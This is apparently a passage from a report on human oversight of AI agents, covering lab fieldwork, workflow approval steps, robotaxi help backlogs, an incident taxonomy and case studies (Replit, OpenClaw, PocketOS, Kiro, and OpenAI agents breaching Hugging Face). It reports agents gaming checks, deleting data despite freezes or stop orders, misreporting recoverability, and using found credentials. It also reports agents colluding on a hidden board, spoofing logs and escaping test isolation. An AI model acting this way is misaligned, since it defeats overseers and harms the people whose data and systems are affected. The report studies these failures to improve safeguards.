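*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do its routine analysis. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

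In everyday use, a log of this session would show a finished task and no intervention, just as it would if the agent had done everything properly.

A second task shows how an expert can check an analysis without reading every step. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the graph did not alternate, something had gone wrong.

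But the same graph could look plausible even if every label were attached to the wrong video frame. An agent can make this error when it moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. Even an expert has to know about this error to look for it, and a user without Ryo's training might not know that the legs should alternate either.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see enough of its work and have enough control over it. A pause button gives people some of this control without showing them what the system can and can't do.

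The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how many instructions to give the agent beforehand. If they gave it few, it had to choose its own method and might choose badly, but if they gave it many, they did much of the thinking they had hoped to delegate. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions than with long ones, but cost less to run.

The fieldwork shows how errors go unnoticed but not how often. It is mainly about one laboratory, whose scientists reviewed finished runs rather than watching the agents continuously. They were also looking for faults, so they probably checked more carefully than someone who just wanted the result.

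### Workflows with no approval step

Many agents run without anyone at a screen, for instance in n8n, the automation tool in which some workflows ignored a user's refusal. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 workflows that n8n users had shared publicly. They followed the connections from each language model to outside actions, such as sending a message, and checked for an explicit human control in between. They found that approval steps were relatively uncommon.

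Workflow files may not show other kinds of review. One of the published workflows sorts incoming email and saves replies as drafts. It needs no approval step because a reply goes out only when the user opens the draft and sends it. The shoe shop's agent worked this way in its first month.

The files also don't show how a workflow behaves when it runs, or whether someone checks the results later. They are templates for others to adapt, so a company might add an approval step before using one. The finding covers only published templates, and businesses may supervise their private workflows more or less closely. But someone who copies a template unchanged also keeps its author's decision about whether to require approval.

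### When every agent asks at once

An approval step works only if somebody is available to answer. Robotaxi companies face this problem on a large scale, because their cars sometimes send requests for help to remote staff.

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may ask a person to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden peak in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

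An invented example shows why such a backlog can last. Suppose 20 helpers can each answer ten requests an hour, or 200 in total, and the cars normally send 100. The helpers are busy half the time and can usually answer at once. Then a power cut produces 300 extra requests. The helpers still have to answer the 100 routine requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes three hours to clear. In general, if *B* requests are waiting, the helpers can answer *c* an hour and *a* new ones arrive each hour, the time to clear the backlog is

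*T* = *B* / (*c* − *a*)

provided that *c* is greater than *a*.

| Helpers | Requests they can answer per hour | Share of time busy on a normal day | Time to clear 300 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 83% | 15 hours |
| 20 | 200 | 50% | 3 hours |
| 40 | 400 | 25% | 1 hour |

On a normal day, the company with 12 helpers looks efficient and the one with 40 looks wasteful.

Even with 20 helpers, many answers would come too late. If the helpers take the 300 requests in order, the last car waits an hour and a half. If every car needs an answer within ten minutes, the helpers can reach only about 33 in time.

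Planning from the average number of requests would miss this risk. If cars asked for help independently, at an average of 100 requests an hour, the hourly total would typically vary by about ten either way, and an extra 300 would almost never happen by chance. A power cut can cause such a surge because it gives many cars the same reason to ask at once, much as the slow bank gave the refund agent the same false reason to retry nine payments.

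If all 300 requests are about dark traffic lights, one person could confirm the rule for every car, although a wrong answer would then affect all 300. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests, and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company can also choose what a car does while it waits for an answer. A refund can stay on hold until morning, but a car that stops in a junction blocks the traffic behind it, so it needs somewhere safe to pull over before it sends a request.

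## What incidents show about failed interventions and missing records

Records of everyday use rarely reveal harm that nobody noticed. Incident reports start from the harm and work backwards, so they can show where an attempt to intervene failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang et al.) analyses 695 reported incidents from 2016 to 2026.

### Twelve kinds of failure

The incidents came from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang and colleagues searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for a tag that marks incidents as "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They rejected 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and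 the people using or encountering it.

The researchers define agents broadly enough to include voice assistants and companion chatbots, so many of the incidents involve systems that mostly talk. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the analysis. If that share holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category.

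Two of the researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for autonomy. They counted autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent led the work and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

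| Failure | What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | People could not tell that it was an AI, or what role it had | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user could not see what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
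| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The problem was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop the action | 60 | 6 | 54 |
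| Failed intervention or handoff | Somebody tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moved away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
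| Unhealthy dependency | People came to rely on the agent for support, judgement or their own work | 54 | 49 | 5 |

One incident can appear in several rows. All twelve failures occurred at both levels of autonomy.

High-autonomy cases make up 35% of the collection but 90% of the incidents in which nobody could intervene in time. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every contribution can usually stop the next one. In the six low-autonomy cases among these incidents, nobody could intervene because the output reached its audience as soon as the system produced it. For example, Apple's news summaries announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place.

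Failed interventions do not show the same pattern. High-autonomy cases account for 17 of the 42, or 40%, which is close to their share of the whole collection. But the kind of failure differs with the level of autonomy. At low autonomy, the person was usually objecting to something in a conversation. For example, users of the Replika chatbot rejected its sexual advances, but the advances continued. At high autonomy, the agent kept acting while people tried to intervene. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping the bot would not have recalled those already on the road.

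### Why these counts are not rates

The collection contains only failures that somebody noticed and published. Suppose companies run attended and unattended agents a million times each, and each group has 1,000 failures in which nobody could intervene in time. If journalists report 5% of the unattended failures, because a deleted database is more newsworthy, but only 0.5% of the attended ones, 50 unattended cases and five attended ones would be public. About 91% of the reported cases would involve unattended agents, although both groups failed equally often.

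Successful interventions are also missing. If the clerk in the shoe shop stops the refund agent after its first duplicate payment, no newspaper will cover it. The 42 failed interventions therefore cannot show how often a stop button works.

The counts also cannot prove that autonomy caused the failures, because most of the high-autonomy incidents come from later years, when the products, their uses and journalists' interests had all changed. Wang and colleagues recognise this and draw no conclusions from the size of the differences. They propose testing the same model on the same task while changing only how people are involved.

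Neither collection records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. The comparison needs these details, which have to come from individual cases such as the following four.

### Replit: a freeze that did not block anything

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent still deleted a live database containing information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

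The freeze failed because the agent could still change the database. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition in a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others.

Lemkin then asked the agent whether he could restore the data. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, the temporary loss could have become permanent.

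The agent also said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This explanation came after the deletion and is not good evidence of the cause. Lemkin told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's statements about the data instead of relying on them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started automatically separating development databases from live ones and had improved its rollback system. He said it was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases deals with the first failure because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

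### OpenClaw: a stop message that did not stop the process

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems behave as people intend, gave the OpenClaw agent access to her email in February 2026. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent began deleting messages in bulk and that she could not stop it from her phone. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended its processes there.

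Yue had used the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox. She believes her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the agent's history, which removed her instruction to wait. She could not fully explain the incident, because she had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and may have missed one.

Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete them.

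In this case, Yue noticed the problem, understood it and told the agent to stop, but the order did not take effect. Her messages went to the agent as part of the conversation, while ending the processes stopped it from outside. The messages may have failed because the agent kept carrying out actions before it dealt with them, as Agno did in the tests of withdrawn approvals. Yue needed extra time because she had to reach another device.

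Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive the next compression better than an instruction in a conversation, but it works only if the agent loads and follows it. Her original request was for suggestions, which required only permission to read email.

### PocketOS: a safeguard on the other route

In April 2026, an agent in the Cursor programming tool deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had been doing a routine job in the company's test environment. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, said the deletion took about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

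An AI agent sent a request to delete a database, though nobody had told it to. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used an access token it had found on the user's computer. The token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project.

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. When a customer deleted data through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing it, so the customer had time to undo the deletion. But the agent used the API, where deletion took effect immediately.

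PocketOS may not have been the first customer to encounter this gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with data deleted on 13 April, about two weeks before Railway changed its system. A Railway employee explained that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. The thread does not make clear whether an AI agent was involved, but the same safeguard was missing.

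The nine-second deletion became a much longer disruption because the backups also appeared to be gone. Crane described 30 hours of trouble in a post on 25 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway keeps separate backups for disasters and explained that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. The company now waits 48 hours before completing deletions through either route, and also delays deleting the backups.

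Wang and colleagues use this case as an example of an agent acting faster than anyone could react. The example still holds even though the customer got the data back.

### Kiro: two people, one decision

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" of a service that shows customers their cloud costs, according to four people cited by the Financial Times. The service was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

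A two-person check is meant to make two people consider the same action. If the agent inherits the first engineer's permissions and those are enough to go ahead, nobody else has to review its decision to delete the environment, and the engineer may not have considered it either. The check then depends on who owns the permissions rather than who made the decision.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer more permissions than expected, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the incident was much smaller than the headlines suggested, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it.

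Despite this dispute, both accounts say that the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but the engineer might not have chosen to, and the normal review would have given somebody a chance to object. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer".

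The Financial Times also reported that another of Amazon's AI tools had contributed to an earlier disruption. Amazon denied that a second event had affected its cloud business.

### Hugging Face: the records were in two places

In each of those four cases, people knew almost immediately which agent had acted. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, did not know this when agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in internal cybersecurity tests and had meant to keep them off the internet.

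Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, the company disclosed the attack and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

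The same day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack, not yet knowing that its own agents were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had attacked one of its internal systems, and began investigating and revoking credentials. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

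Hugging Face had records of what the agents did to its systems, and OpenAI had records of the agents, but neither set was enough to connect the attack with the people who had started the test. A conversation about credentials revealed the link seven days after the attack ended. Until then, Hugging Face could protect its own systems but didn't know which company to ask to stop the agents. The Journal reported that the models appeared to have been active on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

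OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, but Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had published the exact date of the attack. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected that duration and its description of the affected data. On 30 July, Hugging Face also corrected what it had said about other organisations' involvement.

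### What the investigators reconstructed

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

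The records showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate test environments, had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. Homeland Security News Wire reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that only about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who read only one agent's trace would have missed most of this, because the plan was spread across the agents' messages to each other.

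Some of the records were unreliable. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to make the test accept cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, or falsified, so anyone who treated them all as accurate would have misunderstood part of what happened.

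The investigation also covered only a limited period, a restriction that more logging would not remove. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) states that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. With either set of dates, the investigation could not establish how often similar behaviour had occurred before.

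METR says that to find the causes of such an incident, outside investigators need to interview staff, see complete transcripts or test environments, and run the models in similar situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants them to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR asks for more than a record of what the agents did because investigators also need to test why the agents did it.

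OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the agents in the test were running with fewer safeguards. If the company is right, the problem was partly that it had not used its existing safeguards where its agents were practising cyberattacks. However, this conclusion is about what would have happened under different conditions, and it comes from the company whose controls failed. The report also sets out plans for better alerts, monitoring of models' stated reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

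### From an hour to more than a month

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem the same month. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

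OpenAI took much longer to learn of another incident, in which its agents accessed a portal for Medicare, part of the US public health insurance system. This happened in June 2026, and the company found out in August.

| Incident | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Start of the attack, 11 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Start of the attack, 11 July | OpenAI connects it with its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
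| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI connects it with its agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| Hugging Face | Start of the attack, 11 July | OpenAI and METR publish their reports, 26 August | 46 days |
| AI Security Institute | Detection, 28 July | End of the runs and isolation of the machines | Within an hour |
| Medicare portal | Access, June | OpenAI learns of it, August | Between one and three months |

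These delays have different starting points. The institute's hour starts when it detected the problem and excludes however long the agents had been active before that. OpenAI's nine days start with the attack and include the time before the company knew there was anything to investigate. The figures therefore show that the institute responded quickly once it knew, but not that its monitoring was hundreds of times faster than OpenAI's.

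The institute also had an easier task because it was watching its own machines and knew which test was running on them. Hugging Face saw only the effects on its systems and had to work out where they came from.

### When a record helps and when only a limit would

An earlier warning is more useful when more of the harm is still to come. At PocketOS, an alert would have helped little because the deletion took only nine seconds. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found activity on the message board from 7 July. An alert that day could have given OpenAI about four days to stop the agents before the attack began.

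| Case | Limit that could have prevented the harm | Delay that a better record could have shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | An account that could not change the live database | Finding out that a rollback was possible |
| OpenClaw | Permission to read emails but not delete them | Noticing that the instruction to wait had disappeared |
| PocketOS | A narrower token, or the 48-hour delay on both routes | Finding out that the data was still recoverable |
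| Kiro | A second approval that the engineer's permissions could not replace | Telling the agent's decision apart from the engineer's |
| Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet that held | Connecting the attack with OpenAI's agents |
| Medicare portal | No access from the agents' environment to outside government systems | OpenAI's discovery of the access |

In the first five cases, the people responsible had already thought of a safeguard. Replit's project was under a freeze, Yue had told the agent to wait, Railway delayed deletions, Amazon normally required a second approval, and OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents. None of these safeguards covered the route the agent took. A company could therefore miss the problem if it only checks whether it has an approval rule or a deletion delay. It has to try the forbidden action by every route open to the agent, including tokens saved on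 a computer and permissions borrowed from an employee.

Records can still reduce the harm from a missing limit. A list of recoverable backups, kept outside the agent, could have spared Lemkin the wrong answer and shortened the disruption at PocketOS, though it would not have prevented either deletion. Railway would have prevented the next incident if it had extended its 48-hour delay as soon as the earlier data loss was reported on its support forum.

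Attribution, by contrast, can matter long after the attack has ended. Hugging Face had already contained the breach by the time OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so earlier attribution would not have undone the intrusion. It could have helped Hugging Face judge sooner whether the attackers were likely to return, and helped OpenAI check whether they had reached anyone else. This would have required a record that the agents could not alter, linking connections leaving OpenAI's network to a particular test and the person responsible for it.

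A strict limit is not always possible. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to test what the models could do. It could still have restricted which sites the agents reached, but cutting them off completely would have changed the test. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer or employee of the project reviewed the code and rejected it.
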